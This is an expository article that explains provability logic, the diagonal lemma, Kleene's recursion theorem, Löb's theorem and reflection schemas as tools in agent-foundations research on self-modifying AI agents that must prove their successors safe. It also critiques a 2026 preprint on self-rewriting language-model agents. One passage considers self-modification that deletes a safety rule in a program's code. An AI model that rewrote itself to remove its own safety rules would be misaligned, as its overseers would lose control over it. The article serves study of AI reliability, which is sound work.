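# Mathematical Logic and Formal Self-Reference in Reasoning about Self-Modifying Agents

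## The problem of judging a change to one's own code, and the logic it uses

Mathematical logic is the study of formal languages and of which statements in them follow from which others. Since the 1930s it has included a precise account of self-reference, which covers how a system of axioms can describe its own proofs and what it can prove about them. Researchers who study self-modifying agents (programs that can rewrite the code that chooses their actions) have borrowed this account because such a program, when judging a change to its code, has to reason about a modified version of itself.

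A program that runs a chemical plant might be able to open valves and also to replace any part of its own code, including the part that decides which valves to open. If it acts only after proving that the action is safe, then opening a valve requires a proof about pressures and pipes. Replacing its code requires a proof that covers every valve the new version will ever open, in situations that have not yet come up. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) point out in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* that if an agent could compute in advance what its replacement would do in each situation, it would already know all the replacement's decisions, and the replacement would be no smarter than the agent. They compare a military drone, which present verification techniques could show to obey certain rules of engagement, with an artificial general that has to run an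 entire war.

So the proof has to rely on the new code's reasoning. If the new version also acts only on proofs, the old version needs to know that whatever the new one proves is true. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) states this requirement in nearly these terms, and adds that the machine cannot establish even the soundness of its current reasoning. This difficulty comes from theorems of Kurt Gödel and Martin Löb, and is hard to understand without knowing exactly what a proof is and how being true differs from being provable.

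Soares and Fallenstein defend the demand for a proof by pointing out that people who want extreme reliability, for instance in autopilot software, often turn to formal logic. A machine deciding whether to rewrite itself may need something similar for that decision, even if it uses less formal methods for the rest of its reasoning.

### Proof and truth

A formal theory consists of axioms and rules of inference in an exact language. A proof is a finite list of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by one of the rules. The definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* also requires that a mechanical procedure can decide whether a given formula is an axiom and whether a given step applies a rule correctly. When a theory F has a proof of a statement A, logicians write F ⊢ A and read the turnstile, ⊢, as "proves". The turnstile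 is shorthand for talking about F and is not a symbol in F's own language.

The standard example is Peano arithmetic (PA), a theory of the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Its language has a symbol for zero, a mark ′ for "the next number" (so 0′ is 1 and 0′′ is 2), the signs +, × and =, and the logical vocabulary: ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", → for "if … then", ∀ for "for all", ∃ for "there is". Logicians call x′ the successor of x, which has nothing to do with successor agents. Seven axioms fix how these operations behave. Two of them, x + 0 = x and x + y′ = (x + y)′, are enough to prove that 1 + 1 = 2. The second gives 0′ + 0′ = (0′ + 0)′, the first turns 0′ + 0 into 0′, and the result is 0′′. To the seven, PA adds induction:

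φ(0) ∧ ∀x[φ(x) → φ(x′)] → ∀xφ(x)

By induction, if 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. PA has one induction axiom for each formula φ, so it has infinitely many, but checking whether a sentence is one of them is routine. The program in the chemical plant would also use induction. "This code keeps the pressure below the limit at every step" is a statement about all numbers of steps, and the natural way to prove it is to show that the pressure starts below the limit and that, if it is below the limit before a step, it is still below the limit afterwards.

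The seven axioms without induction form a weaker theory, Robinson arithmetic or Q, which gives a simple example of the difference between consistency and soundness. Everything later depends on this distinction. A theory is consistent if it proves no contradiction, and sound if everything it proves is true. Q does not prove that 0 + x = x for every x, because its axiom is x + 0 = x and deriving one from the other takes induction. One can therefore add to Q the claim that 0 + x ≠ x for some x, and the resulting theory is still consistent. It is unsound, however, because no natural number satisfies 0 + x ≠ x.

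A theory can contain a false statement and still be consistent because its axioms can hold in more than one structure. Any structure in which they hold is called a model of the theory. The ordinary natural numbers are the standard model of arithmetic, and "true", without qualification, means true there. Suppose we add two extra objects, a and b, make each its own "next number", and stipulate that n + a = b and n + b = a for every ordinary n. With suitable choices for the remaining sums and products, all seven axioms of Q still hold in this nonstandard model, even though 0 + a is b rather than a. Induction excludes this model, but it cannot exclude every nonstandard model. By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory of this kind leaves some statement neither proved nor refuted, so the statement holds in some models of the theory and fails in others. Some of these models, as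 the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, must contain "infinite" numbers that come after all the ordinary ones.

Consistency and soundness protect an agent that acts on proofs from different errors. An inconsistent theory proves every statement, so an agent that used one could prove any action safe. Consistency rules this out, but only soundness guarantees that an action proved safe is actually safe.

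### Proofs as numbers

PA's formulas are about numbers, but the program in the plant needs to reason about programs and proofs. Gödel connected the two by coding formulas and proofs as numbers. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel Numbering*, each symbol gets a number, such as 1 for the symbol 0, 2 for ′ and 5 for =. A string of symbols is coded as a product of prime powers, with the symbol numbers as exponents. The formula 0 = 0 has the symbol numbers 1, 5, 1, so its code is 2¹ × 3⁵ × 5¹ = 2430. Every number greater than 1 has only one prime factorisation, so the string can be recovered from its code. For example, 18 is 2¹ × 3², and the exponents 1 and 2 stand for 0′. A proof is a list of formulas, so it can be given a number in the same way.

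Operations on text thereby turn into arithmetic. One function takes the code of any formula to the code of its negation. A certain relation holds among three numbers exactly when they code A, "if A then B", and B, which is one step of the rule logicians call modus ponens. Out of such pieces one can build a formula Prf(x, y), true when x codes a proof of the formula that y codes. Putting "there is" in front yields the provability predicate:

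Prov(y) = ∃x Prf(x, y)

Logicians write □φ for Prov applied to the code of φ, and read it "φ is provable". This shorthand is slightly misleading, according to *The Unprovability of Consistency*, a chapter of the textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*, because □φ contains the numeral for φ's code rather than φ itself.

A computer can decide whether x codes a proof of φ (Prf), but not, in general, whether φ has a proof (Prov). To check Prf, a program decodes x into a finite list of formulas, goes through it line by line, and checks whether the last line is φ, so it always ends with a yes or a no. To check Prov, the program can try 0, 1, 2 and so on. It eventually finds a proof if one exists, but otherwise it runs forever without showing that there is none. Searching for a proof of ¬φ at the same time helps only if the theory proves either φ or ¬φ, which by Gödel's first theorem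 it does not always do. No other method works in general either, since provability is undecidable, the only such property among the syntactic properties in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supplement. An agent can limit the length of the proofs it considers so that the search always ends, but it then misses any proof longer than the limit.

What PA can prove about its own proofs is asymmetric in the same way. If φ has a proof, some number codes it, and PA can verify that this number codes a proof of φ, so PA proves □φ. If φ has no proof, PA can verify for each particular number that it does not code a proof of φ, but PA does not prove the general statement that no number does. This failure is a form of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

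The most important case is when φ is a contradiction, written ⊥. Then □⊥ means that PA is inconsistent, and ¬□⊥ means that it is consistent. By the second theorem, if PA is consistent, it cannot prove ¬□⊥. So we can add □⊥ to PA as an axiom without producing a contradiction, which *The Unprovability of Consistency* sets as an exercise. Like the enlarged Q, the resulting theory is consistent but unsound, though its false axiom is about proofs. In its models, some infinite "number" meets the definition of a proof of ⊥, but it does not decode into a list of formulas that anyone could write down.

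An agent that took its beliefs from this theory would never contradict itself, but it could prove that a program searching for a contradiction in PA eventually halts. If it planned to close a valve when the search ended, it could also prove that the valve would close, even though the search would never end and the valve would stay open forever.

### The agent as a theorem prover

The pieces now fit together into a model. Fix a theory T, which might be PA with extra axioms that describe the agent's surroundings. The agent's beliefs are theorems of T (at any given moment, those it has got round to proving), and its goal is a formula G. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* imposes the condition that the agent, M₁, acts only if it can prove that doing so will achieve G. In symbols, M₁ performs an action a only after it has found a proof that

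T ⊢ (M₁ does a → G)

T can also describe the agent's code. A program is a text, so it has a code number, and so does a finished run of the program, which is a finite sequence of states. "Program p halts on input x with output y" becomes "there is a number that codes such a run", which has the same form as □φ. Soares and Fallenstein give a more concrete example, a Rube Goldberg machine in a box that takes in a ball and drops it into one of two chutes. The language of PA contains a sentence that is true if and only if the ball lands in the top chute. A reasoner can have this sentence without having a proof of it, since it may know exactly how the machine is built and still not have had time to work out where the ball goes.

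An agent can reason about a new version of itself as it would about any other program. The new version is a text whose code is some number p, and the agent has to prove a sentence about what p will do. That sentence is the same whether p will run on a second computer or in the memory where the agent now runs. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of the problems of agents that are part of the world they act on, takes the same view. It treats making a tool, making a new agent and simply learning as ways for an agent to improve, and says that to an embedded agent its own future self "is just another part of the environment". Self-modification is thus a case of building a successor, where an agent's successor can be either another agent it builds or the agent it becomes.

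"It will still be me" is not an axiom of T, and nothing about safety follows from it. If a second agent, M₂, reported that a particular valve was safe to open, M₁ could consider that one judgement on its merits. But when M₁ hands over control, it approves all of M₂'s judgements in advance, unseen. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* treats this general permission to delegate as the harder of the two problems.

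The model is narrow by design. It assumes that someone can write the goal down as G, whereas *Embedded Agency* observes that a human or an AI may not understand its own goals well enough to do so. It also makes every belief a theorem. According to *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), the study of which properties agents keep over time began with agents that must prove their actions meet some criterion. The paper itself works with agents that maximise expected utility.

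### What the research guide asked newcomers to learn

Much of the work on such models came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that studies how to make smarter-than-human AI safe. In *A Guide to MIRI’s Research*, a reading list little changed since 2015, Soares advised newcomers to learn the basics of computation, logic and probability first. He suggested starting with set theory, because mathematicians formalise most of modern mathematics in it. Computability came next because its theorems establish what machines can and cannot do, and probability because all the institute's research areas involved reasoning under uncertainty. For self-modifying agents he added first-order logic, the kind of logic in which PA is written, because the institute's toy models largely used it. For models in which several agents prove things about one another, he recommended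 provability logic, the study of the laws that □ obeys.

Soares argues that an agent cannot predict a smarter one in detail, so it must reason about the smarter agent abstractly and still reach very high confidence. The right tool for this would almost certainly have to handle uncertainty about mathematical facts. No working theory of that kind existed when he wrote, so he recommended proofs as the best formalism available in the meantime. He did not claim that future machines would be theorem provers, and he described the institute's research as closer to pure mathematics than to software engineering.

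A March 2019 note at the top of the guide recommends reading *Embedded Agency* first and includes advice from Scott Garrabrant, who wrote a set of exercises for people entering the field. People sometimes asked him what mathematics to study, and one of his answers was to learn enough to understand all fixed point theorems. A fixed point of a function is an input that the function returns unchanged. In logic, a fixed point is a sentence that a theory proves equivalent to a statement about that sentence.

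## How sentences and programs refer to themselves

A sentence can refer to itself, and a program can print its own text, by storing a text with a gap in it and then filling the gap with the stored text. This avoids the infinite regress that would arise if the sentence had to contain its own quotation, which would have to contain another quotation, and so on. It also means the program doesn't have to contain a complete copy of itself as one of its parts, which is impossible for any finite text.

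### A program that prints itself

This line of Python, a common programming language, prints itself:

`c = 'c = %r; print(c %% c)'; print(c % c)`

The first half stores text under the name c. This text matches the whole program, except for a gap, %r, where the text itself should go. The second half fills the gap with the stored text, in quotation marks, and prints the result. Python prints the doubled %% as a single percent sign. The program uses the stored text twice, as the pattern and as the filling, so it doesn't need to contain a complete copy of itself. Programmers call such a program a quine, after the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine.

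The trick also works in English. The course notes *Recursion Theorem* give the instruction "Print out two copies of the following, the second one in quotes:", followed by the same words in quotation marks. Anyone who follows the instruction reproduces the whole text, including the quoted part.

Nothing here depends on special features of Python. Hadzilacos (2025), in a handout also titled *Recursion Theorem*, builds a quine from Turing machines, the simple idealised computers of computability theory. Write ⟨M⟩ for the code of a program M. One can easily write a program B that takes any code ⟨M⟩ and outputs the code of this two-step program:

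Write ⟨M⟩, then run M on it.

B only manipulates text and does not refer to itself, but when we run it on its own code, it outputs a program that prints itself. This program, which we can call Q, is "write ⟨B⟩, then run B on it". When Q runs, it writes ⟨B⟩ and runs B on it, which outputs the code of Q.

### The recursion theorem

An agent that rewrites itself has to do more with its code than print it. By Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem, it can do anything with its code that a program can do with a text. Let P be any program with two inputs, a program's code and some further input x. Then there is a program R such that, for every x,

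R(x) = P(⟨R⟩, x)

(If P never halts on these inputs, R never halts on x either.) Hadzilacos explains that a programmer can write R as if the language had an instruction "GetSelf" that fetches the code of the program being written. His example is the factorial function. Let P take the code ⟨M⟩ of a program M and a number x, and output 1 if x is 0, and otherwise x times the output of M on x − 1. P is an ordinary program, and if M always outputs 3, then P outputs 3x for every x above 0. The theorem provides a program R that uses its own code as ⟨M⟩, so R computes 1 × 2 × … × x.

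The proof extends the construction of Q. Let B+P be the program that runs B on its first input and passes the result and x to P. Let R be the program "write ⟨B+P⟩, then run B+P on it and x". When R runs, B receives ⟨B+P⟩ and turns it into the code of "write ⟨B+P⟩, then run B+P on it and x", which is the code of R. P therefore receives ⟨R⟩ and x, as required.

Kleene published the theorem in 1938, stating and proving it in two lines of a short note. Moschovakis (2010) reports in *Kleene's Amazing Second Recursion Theorem* that some of Kleene's students once asked him how he had found the proof, and he replied, perhaps facetiously, that he had just "fiddled around".

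The theorem is also a fixed point theorem. Let f be any computable procedure that takes the text of a program and returns the text of a program. Choose P so that it applies f to its first input and runs the resulting program on x. The theorem yields a program R that computes the same function as f(⟨R⟩). So every computable method of rewriting programs leaves the behaviour of at least one program unchanged.

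A program can have access to its own code and still be unable to work out everything about its own behaviour. Suppose a program D could always tell correctly whether any given program is safe. Assume that safety depends only on what a program computes, and that some programs are safe and others are not. By the recursion theorem, there is a program R that fetches its own code and runs D on it. If D answers "safe", R behaves like some unsafe program, and if D answers "unsafe", R behaves like a safe one. Either way D is wrong about R, so D cannot exist. The same argument works for any property that meets these two assumptions, a result known as Rice's theorem. A checker can still be right about many programs and give no answer on the rest, so an agent can still look for a proof that a particular successor is safe.

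### The diagonal lemma

Quine constructed an English sentence that refers to itself without the words "this sentence":

"Yields falsehood when preceded by its quotation" yields falsehood when preceded by its quotation.

Quine's sentence "'Yields falsehood when preceded by its quotation' yields falsehood when preceded by its quotation" quotes a phrase and claims that putting the phrase after its own quotation produces a false sentence. Doing so produces the original sentence. The construction also works for other properties. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* uses a variant to construct an English sentence that is true if and only if it is unprovable.

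In arithmetic, code numbers take the place of quotation. Let ⌜F⌝ be the numeral for the code of F. A substitution function, diag, does what putting a phrase after its quotation does in English. It takes the code of a formula F(x) to the code of the sentence F(⌜F⌝), in which the numeral for F's code replaces x. For example, if the variable x has the symbol number 12, then the formula x = 0 has the symbol numbers 12, 5, 1 and the code 2¹² × 3⁵ × 5¹ = 4,976,640. Diag takes this number to the code of the sentence "4,976,640 = 0", which is false but refers to the code of the formula it came from.

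Since diag is a simple operation on text, a program can compute it, and PA can represent every computable function. This means that there is a formula Diag(x, y) with which PA proves, for each particular input, what the output is and that there is no other. The diagonal lemma now states that for every formula A(x) there is a sentence G such that

PA ⊢ G ↔ A(⌜G⌝)

where ↔ means "if and only if". The proof goes as follows.

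1. Let F(x) be the formula ∃y(Diag(x, y) ∧ A(y)). It holds of the code of a formula when diag takes that code to a number with the property A.
2. Let G be the sentence F(⌜F⌝). By the definition of diag, the function takes the code of F to the code of G.
3. Written out in full, G is ∃y(Diag(⌜F⌝, y) ∧ A(y)).
4. Since Diag represents the function, PA proves ∀y(Diag(⌜F⌝, y) ↔ y = ⌜G⌝).
5. PA can therefore replace Diag(⌜F⌝, y) in line 3, and proves G ↔ ∃y(y = ⌜G⌝ ∧ A(y)).
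6. The right-hand side holds exactly when A(⌜G⌝) does, so PA proves G ↔ A(⌜G⌝).

G contains the numeral for F's code and a description of the substitution that turns F into G. It cannot contain the numeral for its own code, because the numeral for n contains n marks and the code of a formula is always larger than the number of symbols in it. In the Python program, the stored text corresponds to F, and the instruction that fills the gap corresponds to the substitution. The proof also works for any theory that can represent diag, including Robinson arithmetic and every extension of PA.

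### "Is not true"

English sentences obey a simple rule about truth: "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. A truth predicate for PA would be a formula True(x) for which PA proved the corresponding statement for every sentence A:

True(⌜A⌝) ↔ A

Alfred Tarski proved that if PA is consistent, there is no formula True(x) such that PA proves True(⌜φ⌝) ↔ φ for every sentence φ. Suppose there were one. The diagonal lemma, applied to ¬True(x), gives a sentence L such that PA proves L ↔ ¬True(⌜L⌝). L is the formal version of the liar sentence, "this sentence is not true". But PA would also prove True(⌜L⌝) ↔ L, so it would prove L ↔ ¬L, which is a contradiction.

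No formula of arithmetic picks out exactly the true sentences of arithmetic, even if we don't require PA to prove that it does. If one did, the sentence L would be true exactly when it was not true. Set theory can define truth for the sentences of arithmetic, but the same argument shows that it cannot define truth for its own sentences.

Tarski's theorem restricts how an agent can express trust in its successor. The agent would like to prove a single sentence, "everything my successor proves is true", but if the successor's proofs can be about any sentence in the agent's language, the agent has no formula for "true" to put in it. It can only use an infinite list of statements, "if φ is provable, then φ", with one entry for each φ. (If the agent assigns probabilities to sentences instead of proving them, it can get round part of Tarski's limit.)

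### "Is not provable"

If we apply the lemma to "is not provable", we get Gödel's sentence G, for which PA proves

G ↔ ¬□G

G resembles the liar sentence, but it does not lead to a contradiction. The liar argument needs to infer "A is true" from A and A from "A is true". Neither inference holds in general for provability, because a true sentence may have no proof and PA does not prove □A → A for every A. G can therefore be true and unprovable, and it is both if PA is sound.

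We can't rule out G the way we ruled out the liar sentence L. L would exist only if PA had a truth predicate, so we can conclude that PA has none. But PA does have a provability predicate, as *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* points out, so by the diagonal lemma it also has G.

### "If this is provable, then φ"

Curry's paradox is a way of proving anything. In its next chapter, *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* (also the source for the formal version) takes S to be the sentence "if S is true, then Santa Claus exists". Assume that S is true. Then, as S states, if S is true, Santa Claus exists. Since we assumed that S is true, Santa Claus exists. We have now shown that *if* S is true, then Santa Claus exists. This is S itself, so S is true, and therefore Santa Claus exists.

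If PA had a truth predicate, it could go through this argument with any φ in place of Santa Claus, and would prove every sentence. That is another way to reach Tarski's theorem. If we replace "true" by "provable", the lemma gives a sentence S such that PA proves

S ↔ (□S → φ)

The argument now fails near the beginning, because in PA we cannot infer S from the assumption that S is provable, as we could from the assumption that S is true. We can infer only that φ is also provable, since a proof of S could be extended to a proof of φ. Inferring φ itself requires the extra premise □φ → φ.

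Suppose PA proves the premise "if φ is provable, then φ" for some particular φ. Then the rest of Curry's argument applies, and PA proves φ. This result is Löb's theorem. A truth predicate would come with the corresponding premise, "if φ is true, then φ", for every φ, including false ones, so Curry's argument would produce a contradiction. PA proves the premise about provability only for some φ, and by Löb's theorem PA also proves each of these φ.

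### Self-rewriting programs and language models

The recursion theorem has recently come up in a debate about large language models, the trained networks behind chatbots. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026), a preprint from July 2026, argues that a system can keep improving itself without outside help only if it can simulate its own operation. The argument starts from John von Neumann's work in the late 1940s on machines that build copies of themselves. Von Neumann's machine carries a tape with a description of the machine. It follows the description to build a new machine, then gives the new machine a copy of the tape. A quine uses its description of itself in the same two ways, but it prints text instead of building a machine.

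Zhang and colleagues use simulation instead of construction. Their program fetches its own source code, simulates itself for a limited number of steps, evaluates the record of the simulation, and outputs a modified version of its code, which runs next. The step limit guarantees that the simulation ends. The code consists of a body that does the work and a description from which the program can reconstruct the body. Whenever the program edits the body, it also generates a matching description.

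The recursion theorem does show that there are programs that *output* their own modified versions. The equation in the paper, however, uses the fixed point version of the theorem, and so defines a program that computes the same function as its modified version. This is easy to repair by using Kleene's version and letting P(⟨R⟩, x) be the modified code.

The paper's completeness theorem is harder to accept as it stands. According to the theorem, any program of this kind can reach every possible source code in finitely many rewrites, and every program along the way can still rewrite itself. The proof uses an evaluator that accepts everything. One modifier goes through all possible texts as stored data until it reaches the target, and another then outputs the target. But by the paper's own definition, a program computes its next version with the evaluator and modifier it already has, so a program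 whose modifier always returns the code unchanged never becomes anything else. The proof shows that one can reach any source code if one is free to choose the evaluator and modifiers, and this has little to do with improvement.

This matters because Zhang and colleagues infer that no safety rule within a program's code is guaranteed to survive, so only a barrier outside the program can protect it. Some modifier would delete the rule, but whether a given program ever will depends on the modifier it has, and one might be able to prove whether it will. Their claim that no general procedure can determine whether a modification is an improvement is better supported, since it follows from Rice's theorem.

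Zhang and colleagues distinguish a language model from an agent built around one, which also includes ordinary code that calls the model. The recursion theorem applies directly to that code. Their example is the Gödel Agent, a 2025 system that rewrites its code but leaves the model unchanged. The model's own behavior depends on its weights, the numbers set by training. Zhang and colleagues find no established evidence that deployed models can read and control their own weights, which are also far too numerous to fit into the text a model can process at once. They conclude that current models have at most fragmentary knowledge of themselves, and that nobody has shown that these models meet the formal definition.

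They also argue that a model could only describe its weights approximately, because weights are numerical rather than symbolic, and that the errors would build up with each rewrite. This argument is less convincing, because a computer stores weights as a finite file, which a program with the right permissions can copy exactly. Such a program would not need the recursion theorem to obtain its own code. Zhang and colleagues grant that a system needs no internal description if its environment supplies the code, but they do not count such a system as autonomous.

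## What a theory cannot prove about its own proofs

Curry's argument, with "provable" in place of "true", gives the idea behind Löb's theorem but skips some steps. At several points PA has to prove things about its own proofs, and whether it can do so depends on which laws □ obeys. Three laws are enough to prove Löb's theorem and Gödel's second theorem.

### Three conditions on □

Let T be PA, or any theory that adds to PA some axioms that a program can recognise, and let □ stand for provability in T. Logicians call these laws the derivability conditions:

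- P1: If T ⊢ φ, then T ⊢ □φ. Whenever T proves a statement, T also proves that the statement is provable.
- P2: T ⊢ □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ). T proves that if "if φ, then ψ" and φ are both provable, so is ψ.
- P3: T ⊢ □φ → □□φ. T proves that if φ is provable, then it is provable that φ is provable.

P1 holds because a proof of φ has a code number, which T can check. P2 holds because a proof of φ → ψ followed by a proof of φ becomes a proof of ψ when ψ is added as the last line. PA can prove that this method always works, since it is simple arithmetic on code numbers. P3 is P1 turned into a theorem of T. Proving it requires carrying out the argument for P1 inside PA, which takes about a dozen pages of tedious work according to *The Unprovability of Consistency*. David Hilbert and Paul Bernays used a clumsier list of conditions in a 1939 textbook, and Löb replaced it with this one in 1955.

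P1 applies only when we have a proof of φ, not when we have merely assumed φ. P1 is easy to confuse with φ → □φ, "if φ is true, then φ is provable", which T does not prove for every φ.

### Gödel's first theorem

Gödel's sentence G is the one for which T proves G ↔ ¬□G. If T proves G, then T also proves □G by P1 and ¬□G by the equivalence, so T is inconsistent. A consistent T therefore does not prove G.

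Now suppose T proves ¬G. By the equivalence, T proves □G, which means "some number codes a proof of G". But if T is consistent, there is no proof of G, and T proves of each particular number that it does not code one. A consistent theory can prove all of these statements if it is unsound. For example, PA with the added axiom □⊥ proves the negation of its own Gödel sentence. Gödel excluded such theories with an extra assumption he called ω-consistency. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser showed that consistency alone is enough if we replace G with a more complicated sentence, roughly "for any proof of this sentence, there is a proof of its negation with a smaller code".

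If T is consistent, G is true, because G is equivalent to the statement that G has no proof in T. The theorem is only about proofs in a particular theory, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a misunderstanding to conclude, as people often do, that some truths cannot be proved at all. If we add G to T as an axiom, the new theory proves G in one line, but it has a new Gödel sentence that it does not prove.

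### Löb's theorem, line by line

Löb's theorem states that if T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ. The proof uses the diagonal lemma to obtain a sentence S such that T proves S ↔ (□S → φ).

1. T ⊢ S → (□S → φ). This is one half of the equivalence.
2. T ⊢ □(S → (□S → φ)), by P1 from line 1.
3. T ⊢ □S → □(□S → φ), by P2 from line 2.
4. T ⊢ □S → (□□S → □φ), by P2 again.
5. T ⊢ □S → □□S, by P3.
6. T ⊢ □S → □φ, from lines 4 and 5.
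7. T ⊢ □φ → φ. This is the assumption of the theorem.
8. T ⊢ □S → φ, from lines 6 and 7.
9. T ⊢ S, from line 8 and the other half of the equivalence.
10. T ⊢ □S, by P1 from line 9.
11. T ⊢ φ, from lines 8 and 10.

Lines 1 to 6 hold for every φ, including false ones. The assumption enters only at line 7.

In 1952 Leon Henkin asked whether a sentence H that is equivalent to its own provability, so that T ⊢ H ↔ □H, is provable. The answer isn't obvious, because H would be true if it had a proof and false if it had none. Löb's theorem shows that T proves H, because T proves □H → H. Löb credited the general form of the theorem to an anonymous referee of his paper, who turned out to be Henkin.

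### Gödel's second theorem

Now let φ be ⊥, a contradiction. The statement □⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to ¬□⊥, the statement that T is consistent. So by Löb's theorem, if T proves that it is consistent, T proves a contradiction.

Gödel instead started from the first half of his first theorem ("if T is consistent, then T does not prove G"), which has a short proof that can be formalized in T. T therefore proves ¬□⊥ → ¬□G, and hence ¬□⊥ → G. If T also proved ¬□⊥, it would prove G, which no consistent T does.

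A theory's proof of its own consistency would give little reason to trust it anyway, because an inconsistent theory proves everything, including its own consistency. The theorem matters more for what it implies about weaker theories. Hilbert had hoped to prove the consistency of strong theories, such as the set theory in which mathematicians formalise most of their work, using only a weak theory that nobody doubts. But if set theory cannot prove its own consistency, no weaker theory can prove it either.

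The proof above does not apply to every definition of provability. Call a statement Rosser-provable if it has a proof and no proof with a smaller code proves its negation. If T is consistent, the Rosser-provable statements are exactly the provable ones, but Rosser-provability does not satisfy all three derivability conditions. T can therefore prove that ⊥ is not Rosser-provable without contradicting the theorem, and it does. T has a proof of ¬⊥ with some code n, and it proves that no number below n codes a proof of ⊥. Any proof of ⊥ would then have a code larger than n, so it would not make ⊥ Rosser-provable. This gives no reason to believe that T is consistent.

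### Why Löb's theorem is surprising

If we give PA the code of any particular proof of φ, PA can check the proof and also prove φ. In fact, for every number n and every sentence φ, PA proves

Prf(n, ⌜φ⌝) → φ

If n codes a proof of φ, then PA proves φ, and so proves every statement of the form "if …, then φ". If n does not code a proof of φ, PA can verify that the "if" part is false.

So PA proves "if 0 codes a proof of φ, then φ", "if 1 codes a proof of φ, then φ", and so on for every number. The statement □φ → φ generalises these to all numbers at once. By Löb's theorem, PA proves this only when it already proves φ, so PA never proves the generalisation for a statement that it can neither prove nor refute.

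The obstacle is the infinite "numbers" in nonstandard models. PA cannot rule out that one of them satisfies the definition of a proof of φ while φ is false.

*The Unprovability of Consistency* gives a version about belief. Suppose a program can decide which sentences a person believes, and these sentences are consistent with PA. Call a sentence a consequence of the beliefs if PA proves it from them. Then "1 + 1 = 3 is not a consequence of my beliefs" is a consequence of the beliefs only if 1 + 1 = 3 is one too. The chapter calls this highly counterintuitive, since most people would say they believe that 1 + 1 = 3 is not a consequence of their beliefs.

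### Adding the soundness schema

Anyone who accepts the axioms of PA as true presumably also accepts that whatever PA proves is true. The soundness schema puts this into PA's language. Its form for single statements is the list of all sentences

□φ → φ

with one entry for each sentence φ. There is also a form that covers all numbers at once. For each formula φ(x), it contains the sentence

∀x(□φ(ẋ) → φ(x))

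The dot means that the numeral for x replaces the variable, so □φ(ẋ) is true of 5 if PA proves φ(5). Logicians call the two forms local and uniform reflection.

Let PA₁ be PA together with either form of the schema for PA. Since PA₁ proves □⊥ → ⊥, it proves that PA is consistent, which PA does not prove. So PA₁ is stronger than PA, and if PA is sound, so is PA₁. But the □ in the new axioms refers to proofs in PA. PA₁ has its own provability predicate, to which Löb's theorem applies, so PA₁ does not prove its own soundness schema. Adding the schema for PA₁ gives PA₂, and so on.

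We cannot finish this in one step by adopting a theory whose axioms include its own soundness schema. The diagonal lemma lets us define such a theory, but the theory proves □φ → φ for every φ, so by Löb's theorem it proves every φ and is inconsistent.

But we can continue past all the finite steps. Let PA_ω contain the axioms of PA, PA₁, PA₂ and all the rest. A program can still recognise its axioms, so PA_ω has a soundness schema of its own, and adding it gives PA_ω+1. The subscripts are ordinals, which extend counting beyond the finite numbers. After 0, 1, 2, … comes ω, followed by ω + 1, ω + 2, … , ω + ω, and much later ω × ω and ω^ω. Alan Turing began studying such sequences in the 1930s, and the logician Solomon Feferman developed the work further. In *Reflecting on incompleteness*, Feferman (2014) describes the larger theories as ones "whose acceptability is implicit in acceptance of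 the starting theory". The sequence can continue only as long as a program can describe the ordinals, which becomes impossible at the Church–Kleene ordinal.

In a 1951 lecture, Gödel concluded that nobody can consistently claim to see with certainty both that a given list of axioms is correct and that it contains all of mathematics. Anyone who sees that the axioms are correct also sees that they are consistent, but their consistency does not follow from the axioms.

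Ordinals also measure how much stronger each theory is. From any ordinal, we can step down only finitely many times before reaching 0. This justifies transfinite induction, which extends ordinary induction to the ordinals. The stronger a theory is, the further up the ordinals it can prove that such induction works. PA can prove this for ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and every other finite tower of ω's, but not for ε₀, the first ordinal above them all. In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen proved the consistency of PA by transfinite induction up to ε₀, so by Gödel's second theorem PA cannot prove this induction principle. Adding the schema for all numbers at once raises the limit from ε₀ to ε₁, the next ordinal α for which ω^α = α. Adding the schema for single statements leaves the limit at ε₀ but strengthens the theory in other ways.

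### Goodstein sequences

Reuben Goodstein's sequences are a concrete example of the difference between the two forms. Each sequence starts with a number written in base 2, with its exponents, their exponents, and so on also written in base 2. Replacing every 2 with 3 and subtracting 1 gives the next term. That term is written in base 3 in the same way, then every 3 is replaced with 4 and 1 is subtracted, and the process continues.

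Starting from 3, which is 2 + 1, we get 3 + 1 − 1 = 3. In base 3 this is just the base itself, so the next number is 4 − 1 = 3. Now 3 is smaller than the base, changing the base has no effect, and the sequence goes 2, 1, 0. Starting from 4, the numbers grow at first:

| Base | Number | Written in that base | With ω for the base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2² | ω^ω |
| 3 | 26 | 2 × 3² + 2 × 3 + 2 | ω² × 2 + ω × 2 + 2 |
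| 4 | 41 | 2 × 4² + 2 × 4 + 1 | ω² × 2 + ω × 2 + 1 |
| 5 | 60 | 2 × 5² + 2 × 5 | ω² × 2 + ω × 2 |
| 6 | 83 | 2 × 6² + 6 + 5 | ω² × 2 + ω + 5 |

This sequence also reaches 0 eventually, but the number of steps it takes has more than 120 million digits.

Goodstein proved in 1944 that every such sequence ends at 0. Replacing the base with ω, as in the last column of the table, turns each number into an ordinal below ε₀. Changing the base does not affect this ordinal, and subtracting 1 makes it smaller. Since ordinals cannot decrease forever, the sequence has to end.

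Let φ(x) be the statement that the sequence starting from x ends. For any particular starting number, all the ordinals lie below some finite tower of ω's. PA can prove induction up to that tower, and so it proves φ(4), φ(5) and so on. There is also a general recipe for writing these proofs, and PA can prove that the recipe works for every number. But Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that PA does not prove that every Goodstein sequence ends. So

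PA ⊢ ∀x □φ(ẋ), but PA does not prove ∀x φ(x).

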